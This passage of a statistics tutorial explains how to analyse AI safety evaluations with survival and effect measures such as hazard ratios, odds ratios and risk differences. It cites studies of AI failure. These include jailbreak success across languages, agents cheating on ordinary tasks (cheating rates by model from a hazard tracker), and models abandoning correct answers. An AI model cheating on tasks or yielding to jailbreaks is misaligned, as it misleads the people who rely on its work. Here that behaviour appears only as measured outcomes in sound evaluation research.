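In his 2010 commentary "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios", the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán warned that a single hazard ratio can mislead because the ratio may change over time, and that the ratio for any one period has a built-in selection bias. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, explain that the ratio compares people who have survived so far under one treatment with those who have survived so far under the other. These groups are usually not comparable, even in a randomised trial. According to *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Hernán argued that this selection could make a treatment that is harmful throughout seem protective late in the trial.

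Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized*, turned the objection into a formula. Statisticians call unmeasured differences in risk frailty, and for prompts this corresponds to difficulty. If the treatment multiplies everyone's hazard by the same factor, then

observed ratio = true ratio × (average frailty of the treated survivors / average frailty of the untreated survivors)

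We can check this at the third attempt by measuring a prompt's frailty as its hazard under the old version. The average frailty is 25.4% among the prompts left in the new version's pool and 19.4% among those left in the old version's. The hazard ratio is therefore 0.5 × 25.4 / 19.4 = 0.65, which matches the table.

Post and colleagues also show that if the effect can differ between individuals, any observed hazard ratio is compatible with any true one. Even when the effect is the same for everyone, data with one event per person cannot distinguish frailty from an effect that changes over time. Repeated events in the same person could in principle separate the two, but this is impossible when the event is death. A safety team can restart the same prompt as often as it likes and estimate that prompt's own hazard at each attempt.

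Running both versions on every prompt also lets a team calculate an alternative hazard ratio, which Martinussen and colleagues proposed and Post and colleagues mention. It covers only people who would have survived so far under either treatment. Nobody can identify those people in a trial, but a team with a paired design can identify the equivalent prompts because it has seen both versions attempt them. In the example, about 28% of the prompts get through four attempts without a failure under both versions. Among these, the fifth-attempt hazards are 11.4% and 5.7%, so the ratio is again 0.5.

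Bartlett and colleagues accept that selection occurs but reject the conclusion that hazard ratios are not causal. They define a population-level causal effect as a comparison between the outcomes if everyone received one treatment and the outcomes if everyone received the other. The hazard at a given attempt is a feature of each set of outcomes, so the ratio of 0.79 qualifies. It correctly compares the new version's failure rate with the old version's, each calculated among the prompts on which that version has not yet failed. It does not give the effect on any particular prompt. *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (2023) gives a mathematical defence and cites an earlier one by Prentice and Aragaki, who analysed the Women's Health Initiative's hormone trials.

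Adjusting for covariates gives a conditional hazard ratio, which Bartlett and colleagues consider meaningful if the statistical model is correct. In the example, adjusting for the easy/hard label gives a ratio of 0.5 at every attempt. A real label would leave some differences among the hard prompts, so the ratio would drift within that group for the same reason as before.

Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda (2026), in *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates*, give an example from a trial of longer hormone treatment in 1,116 men with prostate cancer. The hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 0.84 without covariates and 0.81 after adjustment for tumour grade, tumour stage, age and prostate-specific antigen level.

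In their simulations, the 95% interval from an unadjusted Cox model contained the conditional hazard ratio 94.1% of the time when the omitted covariate was weak, but only 59.3% when it was strong. They call this bias, but the unadjusted model estimates a different quantity. A test for whether the treatment has any effect is still valid, because the two pools stay alike if it has none.

### First failures in AI evaluations

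Comparisons among survivors also occur in AI studies that never mention hazards. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests eight models on three-turn medical scenarios. Its main outcome is the share of scenarios with a safe first answer in which a later answer is unsafe. Each model therefore has its own set of eligible scenarios, which is why the study reports the denominator for each rate.

The failure rate among scenarios with a safe first answer can favour the worse model. Suppose half the scenarios are hard, and both models have a 5% chance of failing at each turn on the easy ones. On the hard ones, model A always fails at the first turn, while model B has a 40% chance of failing at each turn. Among scenarios with a safe first answer, about 10% later fail under A and 31% under B, although B is safer on hard scenarios and no worse on easy ones. A's rate is lower only because it fails every hard scenario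 at the first turn, which leaves only easy scenarios in the calculation.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, handle differences in difficulty more directly. They tested AI agents on 44 harmful behaviours, each in four wordings, with up to ten attempts per wording. They stopped at the first success and treated wordings with no success after ten attempts as censored. They tested three of the models in seven languages. To compare languages, they fitted a Cox model stratified by harmful intent, which gives each behaviour its own baseline hazard but assumes that the effect of language is the same for every behaviour. The resulting hazard ratios therefore compare languages on the same behaviour.

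For Qwen3-Next, the 95% intervals for the hazard ratio relative to English were 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu and 0.62 to 0.98 for Hindi, so the model was harder to break in those languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Stratifying removes differences between behaviours but not between the four wordings of one behaviour, so a little selection may remain.

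They also report the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, which adds up the share of prompts on which the model has failed by each attempt from the first to the tenth. Subtracting it from ten gives the average number of attempts the model withstands. The measure distinguishes models that eventually fail on the same share of prompts but at different speeds.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studies a different failure, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it. The data cover 36,951 turns from nine models, with up to eight follow-up messages after each of 700 questions. Li et al. tested the proportional hazards assumption with Schoenfeld residuals, which show whether a covariate's effect changes over time. The assumption failed for several measures of how far the conversation had moved, most clearly for abrupt changes between consecutive user messages,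 but held for message length and for most subject and difficulty labels.

Li, Krishnan and Padman then compared the Cox model with accelerated failure time models, which describe how a covariate stretches or shrinks the time to failure. They measured the squared error of each model's predicted survival probabilities, averaged over the eight rounds. The error was 0.34 for the Cox model and 0.18 for the Weibull model, the best-known alternative. They attribute the gap largely to the failed assumption, but this is probably not the whole explanation, and the way the predictions were calculated may have contributed. The Cox model did worse than predicting 50% for every conversation, which would give an error of 0.25. Another alternative had an error of 0.000 at round eight, which is implausibly low when 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed.

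Selection also complicates their finding that conversations with more total change in wording were less likely to fail. They suggest that models adapt, but total change can never decrease, so conversations that last longer accumulate more of it. The check with accelerated failure time models does not rule this out, because it used summaries of whole conversations.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials of a task modelled on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as the failure, and agents that waited to the end were censored. The agent took the small reward in about one in six trials.

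The study reports Kaplan–Meier curves and a restricted mean survival time of 16.47 steps, the average time agents waited before giving in. On a 20-step scale, the 82.4% that never gave in would alone contribute 16.48 steps, more than the reported mean, so the calculation seems to count the steps from 0 to 19. A restricted mean is hard to interpret unless the report states where the scale ends.

Bogdanov and colleagues estimated the effects of the experimental conditions with a logistic regression for the chance of giving in at each step. Its coefficients are log odds ratios among agents still waiting. They are therefore non-collapsible, both because the logistic curve is nonlinear and because the agents still waiting are a selected group.

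Judge errors also matter more when the outcome is the first failure. The judge from earlier sections flags 5% of harmless responses, so over ten attempts it would record a failure for 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of prompts that never produced a harmful response. In the study by Talokar and colleagues, human annotators checked 260 verdicts from that study's judge on whether a step of the task had been completed, and found that 99% of the completions it reported were real.

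### Failure by attempt k and restricted mean time

Two other measures avoid the drift because they count every prompt that started, including those that have already failed. One is the probability of failure by attempt k, and the other is the restricted mean, the average number of attempts withstood up to the limit. The restricted mean is the sum S(1) + S(2) + … + S(K) for a limit of K attempts. With a limit of five, the invented suite gives:

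| Prompts | Failed by attempt 5, old | New | Difference | Attempts withstood, old | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 96.9% | 76.3% | −20.6 points | 0.97 | 2.29 | +1.32 |
| Easy | 41.0% | 22.6% | −18.3 points | 3.69 | 4.30 | +0.61 |
| All | 68.9% | 49.4% | −19.5 points | 2.33 | 3.29 | +0.97 |

Each overall difference is the average of the differences for hard and easy prompts, as with any risk difference. But the team must choose a limit on the number of attempts. The new version's advantage in the share of failed prompts is 15 percentage points after one attempt, 19.5 after five and 12 after 20, by which time both versions have failed on most of the suite. Publishing the whole survival curve lets readers choose their own limit.

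Adjusting for difficulty is simple if every prompt runs until it fails or reaches the limit of five attempts. Whether a prompt failed within the limit is a yes-or-no outcome, and the attempts it withstood are a count from 0 to 5, so the earlier methods apply unchanged. With 1,000 prompts split evenly between the versions, adjusting for the easy/hard label narrows the interval for the difference in failure rates from ±6.0 to ±4.9 percentage points, and the interval for the difference in restricted means from ±0.25 to ±0.20 attempts. In both cases, the variance falls by about a third.

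If some conversations end early, the team can standardise the survival curves:

1. Fit a model for the hazard at each attempt, using the version and the difficulty score.
2. Predict the hazards of every prompt under both versions, and multiply them into two survival curves per prompt.
3. Average the curves over the whole suite, separately for each version.
4. Read off the failure probabilities or add up the restricted means, and compare.

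The order of these steps matters because averaging the hazards first would give the old version a constant hazard of 30% and predict that 83% of prompts fail within five attempts, when the true figure is 69%.

*Standardised survival probabilities* presents this approach as a way to report survival regressions, partly because a hazard ratio does not show the absolute size of an effect. A large relative reduction may correspond to a tiny difference in survival. In the prostate cancer trial, the hazard ratio of 0.84 corresponded to a difference in Kaplan–Meier survival of 6.3 percentage points after 5.3 years.

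The hazard model should let the version's effect change between attempts. Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda note that survival curves from an unadjusted Cox model with a constant ratio are biased when a covariate is left out. In their simulations, letting the ratio vary over time left little or no bias. Fitting a separate hazard model for each version would also let the ratio vary.

### Adjusting a marginal hazard ratio

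A team may still have to report a marginal hazard ratio, for instance because an earlier evaluation did. Adding a difficulty score to the Cox model would change the estimand to a conditional hazard ratio. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, from the drug company Amgen, 2026) offers a way to use the score while still estimating the marginal ratio. The method extends the idea of PROCOVA, which adjusts for a prediction trained on past control patients, to survival data.

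The prediction needs a number for each past case that shows whether it failed early or late. Zhou, Liu and colleagues use the martingale residual, which is 1 if the case failed and 0 if it did not, minus the sum of the average hazards over the attempts it went through. For the old version in the example, a prompt that fails at the first attempt has a residual of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. A prompt that does not fail in any of the five attempts has a residual of 0 − (0.300 + 0.243 + 0.194 + 0.159 + 0.135) = −1.03. Any machine learning model can then learn to predict these residuals from the prompts' features.

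The adjustment is a 2024 method by Ye and colleagues. The usual Cox estimate solves an equation that balances the failures in the two arms. Their method subtracts the part of that equation due to chance differences in the score between the arms. As with PROCOVA, a bad score does not invalidate the estimate, which still converges on the marginal hazard ratio in large samples. When the effect is small, the adjustment multiplies both the variance and the number of failures needed for a given power by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and the residuals in the new experiment.

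Zhou, Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each of several situations. With 400 patients and a score trained on well-matched historical data, power rose from 71% to 91%. Power hardly changed when the historical data were uninformative. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% in every situation.

They also reanalysed a colorectal cancer trial with 1,186 patients, using a score trained on 604 control patients from another trial. The hazard ratio for death moved only from 0.907 to 0.899, while the variance of the log hazard ratio fell by 17.6%.

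Adjusting for covariates makes the marginal hazard ratio more precise, but the ratio still changes as attempts accumulate, so the adjusted estimate depends on the attempt limit. A team that reports it should state the limit and show the survival curves beside it.

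## Which effect measure to report

A team can report the result of a randomised comparison as a risk difference, a risk ratio, or a marginal or conditional odds ratio. Statisticians still disagree about which is best. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, quote a 1958 article in the New England Journal of Medicine that already raised the question, and note that recent guidelines give conflicting advice.

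### How the measure changes the impression

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's page lists a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

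| Cheating rates | Difference | Ratio of cheating rates | Ratio of honest rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 points | 5.1 | 1.03 | 5.3 |
| 50.9% and 62.8% | 11.9 points | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are much further apart than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by odds ratio, but much closer by risk difference. Over 1,000 tasks like these, choosing GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 would avoid 33 cases of cheating, while choosing Grok 4.7 over Gemini 3.8 Flash would avoid 119. If we count honest runs instead of cheating runs, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, but the risk ratio generally does not.

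Ratios of small rates are also very uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even if the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra were exact, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10.5.

These impressions can affect decisions. Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies that found that physicians' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on the scale used to report its effect.

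### The case for marginal risk differences

A developer deciding whether to replace the old version wants to know how much harm the change would prevent. The risk difference measures this directly for a stated population of prompts. In the running example, the new version gives about 158 fewer harmful responses per 1,000 prompts, or about one fewer for every six prompts.

A ratio alone doesn't show how many events a treatment would prevent. Colnet and colleagues give data on a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6, both in patients whose untreated risk was 1.5% and in patients whose untreated risk was 20%. Doctors would have to treat 167 of the low-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but 13 of the high-risk patients.

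The marginal risk difference also needs few assumptions. Random assignment is enough to estimate it, and standardisation remains valid in large samples even if the logistic regression is wrong. *Marginal and conditional summary measures* (Remiro-Azócar, Phillippo and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimating a conditional effect may require a correct model, especially when a covariate is continuous or some groups are small. A single conditional odds ratio for the entire suite also assumes that the new version changes the odds of harm by the same factor on every prompt.

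The overall risk difference is the average of the differences on easy and hard prompts. Unlike a conditional odds ratio, it stays the same whichever covariates the team adjusts for.

### The case for conditional odds ratios

A marginal effect is specific to one mix of cases, and the mix in a safety suite is often arbitrary. In the running example, raising the share of hard prompts from 10% to 90% moves the risk difference from −4.3 to −27.1 points, although neither version's behaviour on any prompt changes. A reader with a different mix of prompts can do little with the published risk difference of −15.75 points. The conditional odds ratio is 0.25 in all of these suites.

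The marginal odds ratio does not solve this problem, because it too changes with the mix.

Supporters of conditional odds ratios also argue that risk differences must vary between groups for purely arithmetical reasons, so a smaller fall in the harm rate on easy prompts does not show that the new version handles them less well. Risk ratios have a similar limit when harm increases, since a rate of 60% cannot double. Odds can be multiplied by any positive number, so the odds ratio can in principle be the same for every prompt.

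Item response theory gives one reason to expect this. In the model described earlier, if all prompts have the same discrimination, a safer version raises the log odds of a safe response by the same amount on every prompt, whatever its difficulty.

Another argument is that doctors usually treat one patient at a time and know that patient's age and condition, so an average over people at very different risk is a poor guide. This argument is weaker for a developer that releases one version to everyone, but it applies if the developer can send different prompts to different versions.

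### Does the conditional odds ratio carry over?

We can test this on the running example. Suppose a reader knows the published results from the half-and-half suite and the old version's harm rate on another suite, and wants to predict the new version's rate there.

| Prediction method | Suite with 10% hard prompts | Suite with 90% hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's rate | 6.8% | 45.2% |
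| Subtract 15.75 points | −9.0% | 29.5% |
| Apply the overall risk ratio, 0.39 | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| Apply the overall odds ratio, 0.33 | 2.3% | 21.1% |
| Apply the conditional odds ratio, 0.25, to the overall rate | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Apply 0.25 to each kind of prompt, then average | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| New version's true rate | 2.5% | 18.1% |

The conditional odds ratio correctly predicts the harm rate in a new population only if the reader applies it to each kind of prompt separately and then averages the results. The reader therefore needs to know how difficulty is distributed in that population, even if the odds ratio is the same for every kind of prompt.

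With that information, separate risk differences for easy and hard prompts would serve the reader equally well. But the odds ratio can also be used to predict harm rates at other levels of difficulty. For prompts with an 80% harm rate under the old version, an odds ratio of 0.25 predicts 50% under the new one. This prediction is reliable only if the odds ratio is constant across levels of difficulty.

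The running example was built to satisfy that assumption, but real data may not satisfy it. In the stroke data, the risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, while the odds ratio was 0.60 for low-risk patients and 0.55 for higher-risk patients. However, a constant odds ratio of 0.60 would have given a stroke rate of 13% in the higher-risk group instead of 12%, a difference that only a very large trial could detect. These data are stronger evidence against a constant risk difference than against a constant odds ratio.

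The way a change works can suggest which measure will be constant across prompts. Suppose a new filter blocks 60% of harmful responses, whatever the prompt. The risk ratio is then 0.4 for every prompt, but the odds ratio is 0.40 for prompts with a 2% harm rate before the filter, 0.25 for those at 50% and 0.06 for those at 90%. For harmful treatments, Colnet and colleagues use a model inspired by Russian roulette. One extra round with a one-in-six chance of death multiplies a person's chance of survival by five-sixths, whatever their other risks. Similarly, a new bug that makes 5% of otherwise harmless responses harmful would multiply the harmless share by 0.95 on every prompt.

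Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is generally the easiest measure to carry over to another population. It requires adjustment only for characteristics that change the risk difference and are distributed differently in the new population. Suppose the harm rate falls from 20% to 10% on English prompts and from 40% to 30% on French ones. The overall rate falls by 10 points for any mix of the two languages, so a team can apply the risk difference to a new mix without adjusting for language. The odds ratio is 0.44 for English and 0.64 for French, so the overall odds ratio depends on the mix.

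This advantage is smaller for prompt difficulty, because harm rates can't fall much on prompts where they are already low. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge that, for yes-or-no outcomes, they can separate the treatment effect from the baseline risk only at some levels of baseline risk. In most safety suites, difficulty will change the risk difference, so the team will have to adjust for difficulty.

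Remiro-Azócar and colleagues write that marginal effects usually need weaker assumptions than conditional effects within a trial, but probably need stronger ones to carry over to another population. The marginal odds ratio needs especially strong assumptions because it depends on the full joint distribution of everything that predicts the outcome, including unmeasured factors, even if the conditional odds ratio is constant.

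### When the measures favour different versions

When the effect varies between prompts, a marginal and a conditional measure can rank two versions in opposite orders. Suppose a developer has two candidates to replace the old version. Candidate A divides the odds of harm by 20 on easy prompts but only by 2 on hard ones. Candidate B is the new version from the running example, which divides the odds by 4 on both kinds of prompt.

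The team can summarise the conditional effects in one number by averaging the log odds ratios for the two kinds of prompt and converting the result back to an odds ratio. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues call the average log odds ratio the population-average conditional treatment effect. To calculate a marginal effect, the team would average each version's harm probabilities first and then compare the averages.

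| Version | Harm rate, easy | Harm rate, hard | Average conditional odds ratio | Harm rate, half hard | Harm rate, 1% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 50% | | 26% | 2.48% |
| Candidate A | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.16 | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Candidate B | 0.5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10.25% | 0.70% |

The average conditional odds ratio favours A, but A gives 63% more harmful responses than B on the half-and-half suite. A's twentyfold cut in the odds of harm on easy prompts has a large effect on the average, even though B rarely gives harmful responses to those prompts.

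However, if fewer than about 3% of real prompts are hard, A gives fewer harmful responses than B. The marginal result from the suite would then favour B, the wrong version to release, and the average conditional odds ratio would favour A only by luck. The developer needs each version's harm rate on each kind of prompt and the mix of prompts in real traffic.

If the developer can recognise hard prompts before answering them, it does not have to use one version for all traffic. Sending easy prompts to A and hard ones to B would lower the harm rate to 0.30% in traffic with 1% hard prompts. The developer would be deciding prompt by prompt, so the conditional effects are the relevant ones.

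A team that carries Lin's interactions over from linear to logistic regression can unintentionally report an average conditional odds ratio, because the coefficient on the version changes from a marginal effect to an average conditional log odds ratio.

### Releasing a version to known traffic

For a release decision, the team should report the harm rates it expects in real traffic under each version and the difference between them. If it knows the traffic, it can reweight the suite:

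1. Draw a random sample of recent prompts from real traffic and label their difficulty by the same rule as in the suite.
2. Calculate each version's harm rate in the suite for each label.
3. Multiply each rate by that label's share of traffic, and add up the results for each version.
4. Compare the two totals.

If 1% of prompts are hard, the old version's harm rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.48% and the new version's is 0.70%, about 1.8 percentage points lower.

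Colnet and colleagues describe this method and a shorter one that directly averages the groups' effects. The shorter method may require fewer covariates but works only for collapsible measures. For the risk difference, it gives 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 30, which is again about 1.8 points. For the odds ratio, it would give 0.25, but the overall odds ratio in this traffic is 0.28.

If the team has a detailed difficulty score, it can split the score into bands and weight each prompt by its band's share of traffic divided by that band's share of the suite. In the running example, easy prompts get a weight of 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 and hard ones get 0.01/0.50 = 0.02.

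Those weights also reveal a problem with the suite. Almost all the weight falls on the 500 easy prompts, where the two versions together produce only about six harmful responses. The 95% interval for the reweighted difference is about ±1.9 points, so it includes zero. The experiment clearly shows an improvement on the suite but leaves some doubt about whether there is one on real traffic.

A suite with 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones would narrow the interval to about ±1.4 points, enough to exclude zero. Both intervals are rough because there are few harmful responses, and both are calculated as if the traffic shares were known exactly. A team that wants to find failures and predict harm in traffic may need a separate set of ordinary prompts for the prediction.

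Reweighting assumes that prompts with the same label have the same harm rate in the suite and in traffic. Safety teams tend to pick even their easy prompts from sensitive topics. If easy prompts in real traffic had a harm rate of only 0.2% under the old version, its overall rate would be 0.7%, not 2.48%. Because the old version is already in use, the team can check the assumption by having the judge mark a random sample of its real responses and comparing the harm rate with the reweighted prediction.

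### Comparing results from suites of different difficulty

Suppose two laboratories test the same pair of versions, one on a suite with 10% hard prompts and the other on a suite with 90%. They report falls of 4.3 and 27.1 points. To check whether the results really disagree, they should reweight both suites to the same mix of prompts. With half the prompts hard, both results become 15.75 points.

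This works only if both laboratories define difficulty the same way, for example by using the harm rates of the same earlier models. If they publish only odds ratios, conditional ones are more useful than marginal ones, provided both laboratories adjusted for the same covariates.

Mixing the two kinds is worse. Drug companies face this problem when they compare their drug with a competitor's without a trial that tests them against each other. Each company has tested its own drug against the same control treatment, but the company making the comparison has individual patient data only for its own trial. It adjusts its result to the competitor's patients and then subtracts the competitor's published log odds ratio.

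Remiro-Azócar and colleagues compare six ways of making that adjustment. Two estimate a marginal effect, three estimate the conditional effect for a patient with average covariate values, and one can estimate either a marginal or an average conditional effect. The competitor's published figure may be a different type of effect, in which case subtracting one from the other gives a biased result.

The same could happen with AI models. Suppose two laboratories each develop a model whose odds of harm on every prompt are a quarter of the same reference model's, and test it on the same half-and-half suite. One publishes the conditional odds ratio of 0.25 and the other the marginal odds ratio of 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.77, so the first model appears to have 23% lower odds of harm, although the two models are equally safe.

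Using only marginal odds ratios would remove that error, but the results could still differ because the suites contain different mixes of prompts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes this problem in meta-analysis. One of the six methods, multilevel network meta-regression, avoids both problems. It combines the evidence at the level of conditional effects, predicts outcomes under each treatment, and averages the predictions over the population the decision concerns. Laboratories that share results for individual prompts can do the same.

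### Checking whether harm rose in one category

The overall harm rate can fall while the rate in one category, such as self-harm, rises. A regression with a single odds ratio for the version may not show that rise. In Gringras's scaffolding study, the odds ratio for map-reduce similarly combined effects in opposite directions.

The team should therefore compare the two harm rates within each category and report the risk difference with its interval. Any measure calculated from those two rates will show the same direction of change, but which category improved most can depend on the measure. In the running example, hard prompts improved more by the risk difference, easy prompts improved more by the risk ratio, and both improved equally by the odds ratio.

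The main difficulty is that each category has few prompts. Suppose the 1,000 prompts fall into ten categories of 100, and each version answers 50 prompts per category. If the harm rate for self-harm rises from 4% to 10%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 16. Running both versions on all 100 prompts would narrow the interval to about ±7 points, or somewhat less if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts, but it may still include zero. With random assignment, an 80% chance of detecting this rise would require about 280 prompts per version in that category.

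Looking at ten categories also increases the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed in any of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. Using 99.5% intervals reduces that chance to about 5% but makes each interval 43% wider. It may be more practical to run more prompts from any suspicious category and base the conclusion on the new results.

### What readers need to convert between measures

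Readers can calculate the risk difference, risk ratio and marginal odds ratio from the two overall harm rates. They can't recover the harm rates from an odds ratio alone. If they also know the old version's rate, p, the new version's rate is

new rate = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

This formula works only if the odds ratio and the rate refer to the same prompts, so a conditional odds ratio cannot convert one overall rate into another. A report should therefore state whether an odds ratio is marginal or conditional and, if conditional, list every covariate it adjusts for.

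To convert between marginal and conditional effects, readers need the results at each level of difficulty. For the running example, a short table would be enough:

| Prompts | Share of traffic | Old version, harmful | New version, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 5 of 250 | about 1 of 250 |
| Hard | 1% | 125 of 250 | 50 of 250 |

Readers can use these counts to calculate every effect measure in the running example and approximate intervals, and to reweight the results to their own traffic. If both versions answered every prompt, the report should also give the number of prompts in each group on which only the old version or only the new version was harmful. If the suite contains rewordings of the same request, readers need standard errors that allow for this. When the outcome is the first failure in many attempts, the report can replace the harm rate with the share of prompts that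 have failed by a stated attempt.

A team can publish counts like these without revealing its prompts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but according to Faisal it publishes results for each model in each of the 11 test environments. A company choosing an agent could therefore give more weight to the environments that resemble its own work.
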